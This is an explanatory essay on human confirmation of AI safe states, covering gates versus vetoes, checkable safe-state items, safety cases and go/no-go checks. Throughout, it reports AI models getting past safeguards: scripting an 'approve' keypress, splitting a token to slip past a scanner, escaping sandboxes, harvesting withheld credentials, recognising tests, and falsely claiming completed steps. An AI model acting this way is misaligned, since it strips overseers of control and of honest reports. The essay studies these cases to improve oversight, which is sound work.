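# Requiring human overseers to confirm that an AI system is in a safe state

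## What it means to confirm a safe state

Human confirmation of a safe state is a safety procedure that allows an AI system to start or continue running only after a person has checked and approved it. Railways, ships, aviation and medicine relied on such procedures long before AI developers did. Developers have adopted them as their systems have moved from answering questions to acting on real computers, where a mistake can delete files or publish something that nobody can take back.

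Anthropic's 2026 system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes one such procedure. Staff could use earlier models in tools such as Claude Code, in which a model writes and runs code, as soon as evaluations made during training looked good enough. When a first version of Mythos Preview was ready for internal use, Anthropic kept it out of those tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) and interpretability (what goes on inside it) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For instance, they replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and pressed the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They condensed the findings into a single recommendation to proceed,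 which research leadership reviewed before Anthropic lifted the block.

The testers were trying to establish a safe state, meaning a condition of the system and its surroundings, defined in advance, in which the risk of harm is acceptable. The definition includes the surroundings because the same model may be safe enough when only a handful of testers use it but not when it has write access to a company's code. Acceptable risk is a much weaker standard than zero risk. Anthropic called its exercise "a coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. A fuller claim would need a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

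An overseer is someone whose job is to check an AI system and stop it when necessary, and who has the authority to do both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations have to set up oversight deliberately. They have to assign people to it and train them, and those people need to understand when to act and have the power to do so. A colleague who happens to be watching is therefore not an overseer, and neither is an engineer whose job is to watch the system but who cannot stop it.

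A confirmation is an overseer's positive statement that the system is in a safe state. The system may not start or continue without it. A confirmation becomes an attestation when the overseer signs it and the organisation keeps it on record, so that a named person is accountable for it. In its account of the 24 hours, Anthropic attributes the review to research leadership but names no signatory, so the account is a published example of confirmation but not of attestation.

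### What an AI agent is, and why it has no gauge

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software turns that text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the "harness" (the software that gives the model its tools, memory, credentials and approval rules), the environment in which its actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing any of these parts can change what the agent does. Coding agents, for example, perform differently when designers change the available commands but not the model.

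No instrument shows whether such a combination is safe. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the car's speedometer as an example of a simple supervision device, since it measures speed more accurately than the driver's senses. For AI systems they point to interpretability and explainability tools and to openness about how the system works, which provide evidence that somebody has to interpret. A speedometer also gives the same reading on a test track as on the road, whereas an AI system may behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The company thought this rate low enough, alongside its other evidence, to trust its general picture of the model. Even so, the most concerning behaviours it saw appeared only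 after the 24-hour window, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

### Required confirmation and veto

If nobody in research leadership had been available on the day of the review, the model would have stayed blocked. If Anthropic had instead used the other obvious rule, under which the model goes live after 24 hours unless somebody objects, it would have gone live.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. A process with a gate cannot produce its result without the human's contribution, while a process with a switch runs by itself and the human can redirect or stop it. They observe that a well-known scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then goes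 ahead if there is no veto. The scale treats this step as one more increment of machine authority, but the step also means that the system continues, rather than stops, when the human doesn't answer.

When the overseer is absent, a required confirmation stops both safe and unsafe work, whereas a veto lets both go ahead. Stopping safe work causes delay, or worse where people depend on the system to keep running. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a case of the second failure in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to look for fraud. The system flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. If no reply came, it charged the recipients with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found an error rate of 93%. The people who failed to respond were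 the accused, not an overseer, but the process worked like a veto because it treated silence as consent. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination. That was surely an improvement, but 44% of the fraud allegations that a human had reviewed had also been wrong.

An overseer who overlooks a request has the same effect as one who is away. If confirmation is required, the system can't proceed, and if the overseer only has a veto, it goes unused. But an inattentive overseer may also rubber-stamp the request by confirming without looking. The system then proceeds as if no confirmation were required, and the record suggests that somebody checked. Harm gets past a required confirmation only when the overseer wrongly confirms that the system is safe, whereas it gets past a veto when the overseer does nothing.

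*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approvals are pro forma, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the level set in policy. Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is not an overseer at all. They think an attentive person with a veto can protect people better than a perfunctory approval step, and they interpret the requirement for effective oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in that light. That comparison seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer a veto when the same person could do either job with equal attention.

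A required confirmation must also be enforced where the agent can neither lose the requirement nor give the confirmation itself. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had told an agent running on the OpenClaw software to ask before acting. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that in Yue's real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted the mail. The requirement was only a line of text that the model was meant to remember, and once it was lost, Yue had only a veto, which also failed, at least at first. In the post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue recalls being unable to stop the agent by phone and having to run to the computer.

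Anthropic saw the other weakness with an earlier version of Mythos Preview. After being blocked from launching a second agent with permission checks switched off, the model launched one with the checks on and wrote a script that simulated the keypress for "approve". The permission request appeared and was approved without any overseer responding.

### Before operation, before an action, and at intervals

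An overseer can confirm a safe state at three moments. The earliest is before operation, in a go/no-go check like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar rule that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its release outside the company.

The second moment is just before a single action, when a running agent issues a permission prompt asking a human to approve that step. Some systems ask before every action that could have consequences. Others, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, let the agent run and halt it only on risk signals such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that let an agent work without step-by-step prompting, and found that 36% included human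 approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, or that touched live or outside systems.

A third option is to require confirmation at intervals during operation. Each confirmation lapses unless the overseer renews it, much as a railway dead-man's device brakes the train when the driver stops responding. Renewal matters because the system's state can change after an overseer honestly confirms that it is safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so an agent that is within its limits in the morning may have forgotten some of them by the afternoon.

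An overseer has different information depending on when they confirm that the system is safe. Before operation, they have time to study test results, but the agent has not yet done any real work. At a permission prompt, they can see the proposed action but often not its context. At periodic checks, they can review what the agent has done, but by then it may already have done something wrong.

### Confirming a state and approving an output

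Confirming that an AI system is in a safe state means agreeing that it may keep producing outputs with its present permissions, instructions and surroundings. Approving an output covers only that one email, command or diagnosis. In an example adapted from Gaube and colleagues, a doctor who corrects an AI-written radiology report on one patient is checking an output, while a designer who follows the same tool across many patients to see whether its performance is drifting is checking the system's state.

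An overseer can approve each of an AI system's outputs without confirming that the system is in a safe state. OpenAI describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. An overseer asked to approve one step at a time could have approved them all.

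A system can also be in a safe state and still produce a wrong output, if something in its surroundings, such as a test suite or a second reader, will catch the error before it does damage. A permission prompt is formally a request to approve an output. Answering it confirms that the system is in a safe state only if the overseer can also see what the agent has done so far, what data it holds and what the action will affect.

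### Requests that come too late

Either kind of question has to reach the overseer while the answer can still change the outcome, however much time has passed. If a system holds a day's decisions until a person has reviewed the batch, that person can still prevent any of them. Baum and Laux therefore ask only whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. An agent editing a draft may likewise safely act first and ask afterwards if somebody will inspect the draft before it is used.

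Asking for approval after an irreversible step is too late to keep the system in a safe state. The same long-running OpenAI model took part in an internal trial based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest rules asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. If the agent had asked for approval at that point, a refusal could not have undone the disclosure. The request would only have notified the overseer, who may still be able to limit the damage or tighten the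 rules for next time. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* therefore advises putting the human checkpoint on the irreversible step and leaving the routine ones alone.

### What a confirmation can supply

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a human in an automated process, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and preserving jobs. They complain that policymakers rarely state their reasons, which makes it impossible to judge whether the human is useful. Three of the nine matter most for confirming a safe state. The human may catch and correct a fault, slow the process down so there is time to look, or carry the liability for the decision.

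A procedure can supply any one of these without the others. A compulsory waiting period gives a delay even if nobody uses it to look at anything. An automated scanner can catch faults in milliseconds, but nobody will hold it to account. The most troubling combination is a person who is accountable for a decision but had no real chance to catch the fault. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose builders include humans "to check a box" but never equip the systems to respect human judgement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a US Navy accident that shows the possible consequences, although it involved no confirmation procedure. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed between stations without the crew's knowledge, and the notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman realised.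 The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

Anthropic's 24-hour delay provided some of each. By Anthropic's own account, it was short enough to push the testers towards looking for the most blatant failures. They found that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing covert side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up, but they missed the worst of the problems that emerged later. Leadership answered for the decision, at least within the company. Anthropic intends to repeat the exercise for future models and do more of the testing inside the real tools.

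## Writing down the safe state so that it can be checked

Writing down a safe state means breaking the general claim "the agent is safe", which an overseer cannot check, into statements that a person can find true or false. For example, an overseer can check that the agent's login fails on the company's live servers, or that a test alarm reached the engineer on duty this morning.

A good item leads two people with the same evidence to the same answer. It usually names a version of the system, a number, and a time when the result expires. The writer has to set the number before the results come in, or almost any result can look acceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card. Anthropic found its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, somewhat more useful for biology than earlier ones and decided it was still below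 the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

### Five groups of items

A definition of the safe state needs to cover the model's tested behaviour, its containment and permissions, the monitors, the limits of the intended use, and the overseer. For each of these, the table gives a vague item and a checkable version, written for an imaginary coding agent inside a company. The numbers are only examples.

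| Group | Vague item | Checkable rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Tested behaviour | The model stays within its task. | In 500 test sessions, this version of the model never went beyond its assigned task without asking. |
| Containment and permissions | The agent runs in a sandbox. | In today's test from inside the sandbox, connections to the internet and the live servers failed, and the agent's login could write only to the billing repository. |
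| Monitors | Monitoring is in place. | The monitor covers every session, and in the past 24 hours a staged escape attempt set off an alarm on the duty engineer's phone within 15 minutes. |
| Limits of intended use | The agent is for internal coding. | The agent fixes reported bugs in the billing repository, in sessions of up to two hours, and cannot release code. |
| Overseer | There is a human in the loop. | A named engineer is on duty until 18:00, may stop the agent without asking anyone, and stopped a test session today in under a minute. |

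Behaviour tests can decide whether a model is released. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. It did worse on these tests than its predecessor. But doing better than a predecessor is a poor criterion for a safe state. Anthropic found that every version of Mythos Preview it used looked less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of inclinations. When Mythos Preview did misbehave, the consequences tended to be worse, because it was more capable and staff put it to new uses.

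A list of permissions may not match what an agent can actually reach. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running processes and found credentials that Anthropic had withheld. They also used a tool meant only for editing files to run their own code. An overseer who read the list of permissions would have missed both. A check of the safe state therefore relies on a test in which someone tries the forbidden connection and records that it fails. OpenAI does this continuously, using teams of its strongest models to try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems.

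A model's restraint is no substitute for containment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement in behaviour, but it did not remove the sandbox's weaknesses.

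If a monitor has never raised an alarm, there may have been nothing to detect, or the monitor may be broken. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay shows that the monitor catches a case its builders already knew about. A breach in September was a better test because nobody had staged it. A model exploited a fault in DNS, the service that turns internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing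 the alert three minutes later.

The limits of intended use are easy to leave vague. Anthropic urged the outside organisations that received Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The advice is sensible, but two engineers could disagree about whether it covers a particular server. A checkable limit specifies the repository, the kind of task and the maximum session length. It should also cover only conditions that were tested. Anthropic had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests, and the worst behaviour later appeared in such sessions. If the longest test session lasted two hours, permitted sessions should last no more than two hours.

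All of these items could be true while nobody is awake to answer an alarm. The list therefore also needs to cover whether the overseer is on duty, what they can see, and whether they can stop the agent in practice. Summer Yue had the right to stop the OpenClaw agent but could not do it from a phone, which a drill beforehand might have revealed.

### Missing evidence counts as "not confirmed"

If the overseer finds that the log supporting an item is missing, out of date or inconclusive, the item counts as "not confirmed". This has the same effect as if the item were false, and the system does not start.

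Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a version of this rule that OpenAI adopted for its monitoring in August 2026. When an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong.

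People are more likely to accept an inconclusive result than an absent one. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research progress. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model had not done so. Mowshowitz objects that the best estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the evidence could not rule out a doubling. Under the missing-evidence rule, "less than double" would be unconfirmed even though the best estimate is below 2. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

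The rule increases the false refusal rate (the share of safe cases that the check refuses), since a missing log will sometimes keep a safe system from running. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the system. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, made an early and detailed case for doing this in AI. Drawing on nuclear power and other high-risk industries, they argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that they are keeping each risk below a set threshold, and that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough. One illustrative threshold was a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI systems escaping human control. They contrasted their proposal with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

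AI companies now make similar proposals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but they don't specify how anyone would enforce this.

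### Operating limits and operational design domains

Nuclear engineers have long written down safe states in this way. In the United States, a nuclear plant's operating licence includes technical specifications with "limiting conditions for operation", which list the equipment that must work and the values that must stay within range while the reactor runs. Each condition has a prescribed response and a deadline if it isn't met. Typically, if one of two emergency diesel generators fails, the operators have 72 hours to restore it. If they don't, they must begin to shut the reactor down and complete the first stage within six hours. Engineers and the regulator decided in advance whether one generator is enough, so the operators don't have to decide under pressure.

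The specifications also include a rule for missing evidence. Operators have to test the equipment at fixed intervals, and if they miss a test, they must in principle treat the condition as unmet, even if the generator is probably fine. In practice, they may have a grace period of at least 24 hours to carry out the missed test, because long records show that equipment usually passes an overdue test. That reason may not apply to AI.

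Makers of automated vehicles define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It might cover motorways in dry weather and daylight, below a certain speed. A system that drives without a human fallback must bring the car to a safe stop if it can't continue within its domain. The maker's claims apply only within the domain, since a car that is safe on a dry motorway may well be unsafe on an icy lane.

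AI developers can copy much of this. They can set the limits before anyone is in a hurry, specify a response and a deadline for each one, and repeat the tests on a schedule. They can define a coding agent's domain by naming the repositories and kinds of task it covers and setting a maximum session length.

How engineers set the limits is much harder to copy. Wasil and colleagues cite a requirement that reactor designers show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can connect a failed generator to a figure like that because they understand the physics and have failure records for the parts. Nobody can yet calculate how much a 1% rate of unauthorised actions by an AI system in tests adds to the chance of a disaster.

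An agent also cannot always tell when it is leaving its domain. A self-driving car has rain sensors and a road map, but a coding agent may have no comparable signal when a bug fix turns into a redesign of the customer database, one reasonable step at a time. Software can enforce a limit on session length or network access, but somebody has to judge whether a change is only a bug fix. Unlike a reactor, an agent may also look for ways around its limits, as Mythos Preview did when it searched for credentials.

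### From a checklist to a safety case

A list of safety conditions may omit something that goes wrong, even if every item on it is true. A safety case gives the reasons for thinking that the listed conditions are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to deployment in a particular context, so a case made for one use does not automatically cover another. Anthropic wants the argument to be clear enough to check and, ideally, to put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. It estimates that a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long.

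The method has four steps. For example, suppose a company wants to let the coding agent from the table work for a week.

1. **Claim.** The team states what it wants to show: "For the next seven days, this version of the agent, fixing bugs in the billing repository, will not cause damage that we cannot undo within an hour."
2. **Argument.** The team lists the ways in which such damage could happen. The agent could send customer data out of the company, change the live billing system, or destroy the team's work. The team argues that the sandbox prevents the first two and that backups beyond the agent's reach make the third reversible. The monitor and the overseer are there in case one of these barriers fails.
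3. **Evidence.** For each part of the argument, the team attaches a dated record: today's connection tests, the last successful restore from a backup, the staged alarm, the stop drill and the 500 behaviour tests.
4. **Challenge.** Somebody outside the team tries to break the argument. This reviewer notices that the connection tests covered web traffic but not DNS lookups, through which an agent could smuggle out data. The reviewer also finds that the last restore from a backup took place four months ago.

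Two items therefore change to "not confirmed". The agent does not start until the team has closed the DNS gap and restored a backup.

The example relies more on barriers than on the model's good behaviour because a clean test result can't rule out rare violations. If the true rate of violations is *p* per session, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent sessions is (1 − *p*)^500. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so 500 clean sessions rule out only rates above 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the agent then runs 1,000 sessions in a week, the test result is still compatible with about six violations. Ruling out rarer behaviour takes far more tests. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of Mythos Preview covering up its own wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, a tester would need about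 three million clean sessions.

OpenAI has begun to apply the method to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. By November the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

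The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model inside or outside the company. Some of them would still make good checkable items anywhere, such as OpenAI's recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. Those in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

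Mowshowitz thinks that full adoption would put the company far ahead of current practice but would still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of Mowshowitz's objections is that blocked attempts should count as incidents even when they cause no harm. That seems right, because if an agent tries to escape and the sandbox holds, the containment item is still true, but the team has learned something about the model's behaviour that belongs in the safety case.

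OpenAI has also arranged for outsiders to do some of the checking. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another of Mowshowitz's reviews, describes a four-month project in which a team from the safety lab Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

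A safety case also needs revision when the system changes. Anthropic carries a set of numbered claims from one model to the next and reports only the differences. For Mythos 5.2, greater capability weakened the support for two of the main claims, but the company kept its conclusions because it considered the remaining arguments sufficient. Mowshowitz basically accepts this for now, but fears that a company can dismiss one small change after another until the original argument is no longer credible.

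### When tests do not show how a model behaves in use

The arithmetic above applies only if test sessions resemble real ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and then even millions of clean results would not show that the model is safe in real use.

To look for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. One description read, "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". The tool found such signs in about 29% of test conversations. Of the individual turns, 7.6% showed awareness of a test, usually without any mention of it in the model's output, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company and found such signs in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

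Anthropic considered the 29% low enough to trust its overall picture of the model, though it calls realistic testing an ongoing challenge. The control is less reassuring because it suggests that the model could often tell tests from ordinary work. But the two sets of conversations also differed in content. Many tests put the model in dramatic situations, such as an impending shutdown, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real work might also make a model suspect a test.

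Anthropic tested whether suspecting a test changes what the model does by suppressing the internal patterns associated with that awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and rerunning its behavioural tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly in the form of cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Awareness of tests therefore made the results look somewhat better than they should have, but it didn't account for most of the good behaviour.

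Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this earlier model, from 2025, also showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, by calling out the testers or refusing to answer. That figure counts only open signs of awareness, so it is not comparable with the 29%. Help Net Security reports that the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

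The definition of the safe state can include a condition on test awareness. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. A team could also require that behaviour results stay within their limits when the team suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. Both conditions depend on tools that can read a model's internal activity, and these are still at an early stage of development. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the inner workings of models whose findings could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They proposed testing whether such tools can tell a deceptive model from an honest one when the two give identical outputs.

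Evidence from real use can also correct the tests. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A definition of the safe state should therefore name the kinds of incident that cancel an earlier confirmation.

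Test awareness can also affect some containment checks. When a developer uses a model to attack its own sandbox, the model may make less effort if it recognizes signs of a test, so a failed escape is weaker evidence of containment than it seems. If an engineer tries the blocked connection by hand, the result doesn't depend on the model's test awareness.

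## Running the go/no-go check before operation

A go/no-go check compares one version of a system with the written definition of its safe state before that version goes into operation. The team freezes the version, restricts access to it, runs the tests, and makes one recommendation based on the results. Someone with authority then decides, records the conditions of the decision, and lists the changes that would void it.

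An AI developer can run the check before it releases a model to the public or earlier, before its own staff start using it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives reasons for the earlier check. In July 2026 OpenAI had just reported the break-in at Hugging Face and the unwanted post on GitHub, which both involved versions of models that the public could not use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. Staff also use unreleased models to build the next ones, so a flaw in a model that only staff use could carry over into its successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

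In February 2026, Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important, overlooked detail of the model's documentation.

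### Freezing the version

Test results apply only to the version tested, so the team starts by freezing a snapshot (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training) along with the surrounding software and permissions. The main choice is how early to take the snapshot. Taking it early leaves time to fix any problems the tests reveal, but training continues, so staff may end up using a model that nobody tested. A later snapshot is closer to the model they will use, but everyone has to wait for the results.

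Anthropic tested the first version of its model that was good enough to deploy. In a retrospective, it concluded that it should also have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to find faults in them. That seems the best compromise, because a rehearsal can use a model that only resembles the final one, but the go/no-go decision has to be based on tests of the final model.

Outside evaluators don't always test the version that users get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that, according to Mowshowitz, was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference made the assessment more cautious as a test of whether the model was too capable. If later training had made the model stronger instead, METR's result would have understated the risk.

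The team also needs to keep the test equipment unchanged. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a fault in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had not specified a processor, so the results varied with the hardware each run got. When Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed configuration, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from about 42 times to about 61 times, while the result for Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The fault did no harm here because both figures were far above the level that mattered. If the limit had been 50 times, whether Mythos Preview passed would have depended on the hardware.

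### Restricting access during the tests

While the tests run, the team can let staff use the model with limited tools or, as Anthropic did, keep everyone except the testers away from it. Before Mythos Preview, early snapshots could even run in auto mode, where software approves most actions instead of a person.

A strict block limits both the damage if the model turns out to be unsafe and what the testers can learn, since a small group cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company would give the model. Anthropic acknowledges this tension. Replaying a week of real coding requests reduced the problem, because it gave the testers realistic tasks without opening the model to everyone. But staff had made those requests before they had Mythos Preview, and people tend to give a more capable model longer and harder jobs.

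A team can also give a system access in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using certain tools in its research systems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Working in stages lets the team stop between them, but it is slow. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research.

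### Running the tests

A team with limited time can run a few tests in depth or many shallow ones. Anthropic chose to run many shallow ones, and has described eight of its dozen or so assessments.

| Assessment of Mythos Preview | What the testers wanted to find out |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit, on a larger scale than usual | Whether the model misbehaves in simulated situations |
| The same audit with awareness of tests suppressed | Whether it behaves worse when it does not suspect a test |
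| Tests of abilities useful for evading safeguards | Whether it could get past a monitor if it tried |
| Checks for sandbagging | Whether it deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Tests of reasoning in a single pass | How much it can work out without writing down any steps |
| Replay of a week of internal coding requests | How it behaves on ordinary work |
| Review of recent behaviour in training | Whether it had already acted in unexpected ways |
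| Attacks by security specialists | Whether it would steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys |

Running many tests at once makes the team less likely to overlook a whole type of failure. However, each test gets little time, so rare or slow-building failures can go undetected.

The testers found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious set of instructions instead of following them. But it was skilled at covert side-tasks, tended to claim to have completed steps it hadn't, and knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard math problems. It could also reason more than its predecessor without writing anything down, which makes it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a trace.

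A team also has to decide when to stop testing. A fixed window lets everyone plan, but it may end before the evidence is good enough. The alternative is to test until the evidence meets a set standard. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The drawback is that nobody knows when work can resume. A sensible compromise is to set a date for the decision and treat any item still open then as "not confirmed".

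### Compiling one recommendation

Somebody now has to turn the test results into advice. If the decision-makers receive a dozen separate reports, they have to weigh the results themselves, and each tester may assume that somebody else has raised the most serious problem. A single recommendation forces the testers to agree on what the results mean together, but it can hide disagreement, especially if one specialist is worried and everyone else is satisfied.

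Anthropic's team produced a single recommendation, to go ahead. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models provide for dissents and for "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain what went wrong. These safeguards would also fit a go/no-go check. A recommendation with any dissent attached is still quick to read, and attaching it ensures that the summary doesn't omit the most useful warning.

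Anthropic has also tried using a model to look for omissions. Before publishing the alignment section of the Mythos 5 card, it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out any important concerns. The review rated the draft as fair but noted that it did not explain the reasoning behind decisions that had made some results worse. Anthropic thought the review was slightly more positive than the accompanying list of concerns justified. A model can search far more messages than a person can, but its overall verdict deserves little weight when the report is about a closely related model from the same company.

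### Making the decision

Anthropic gave the final review to research leadership. People close to the research can decide quickly and understand the results, but they may be eager to start using the model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the advisory group ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. These options are useful because people who can only approve or refuse may approve a doubtful system when refusal seems too drastic.

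Another choice is how many people can say no. OpenAI's training guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the power to say no is not limited to one level of management.

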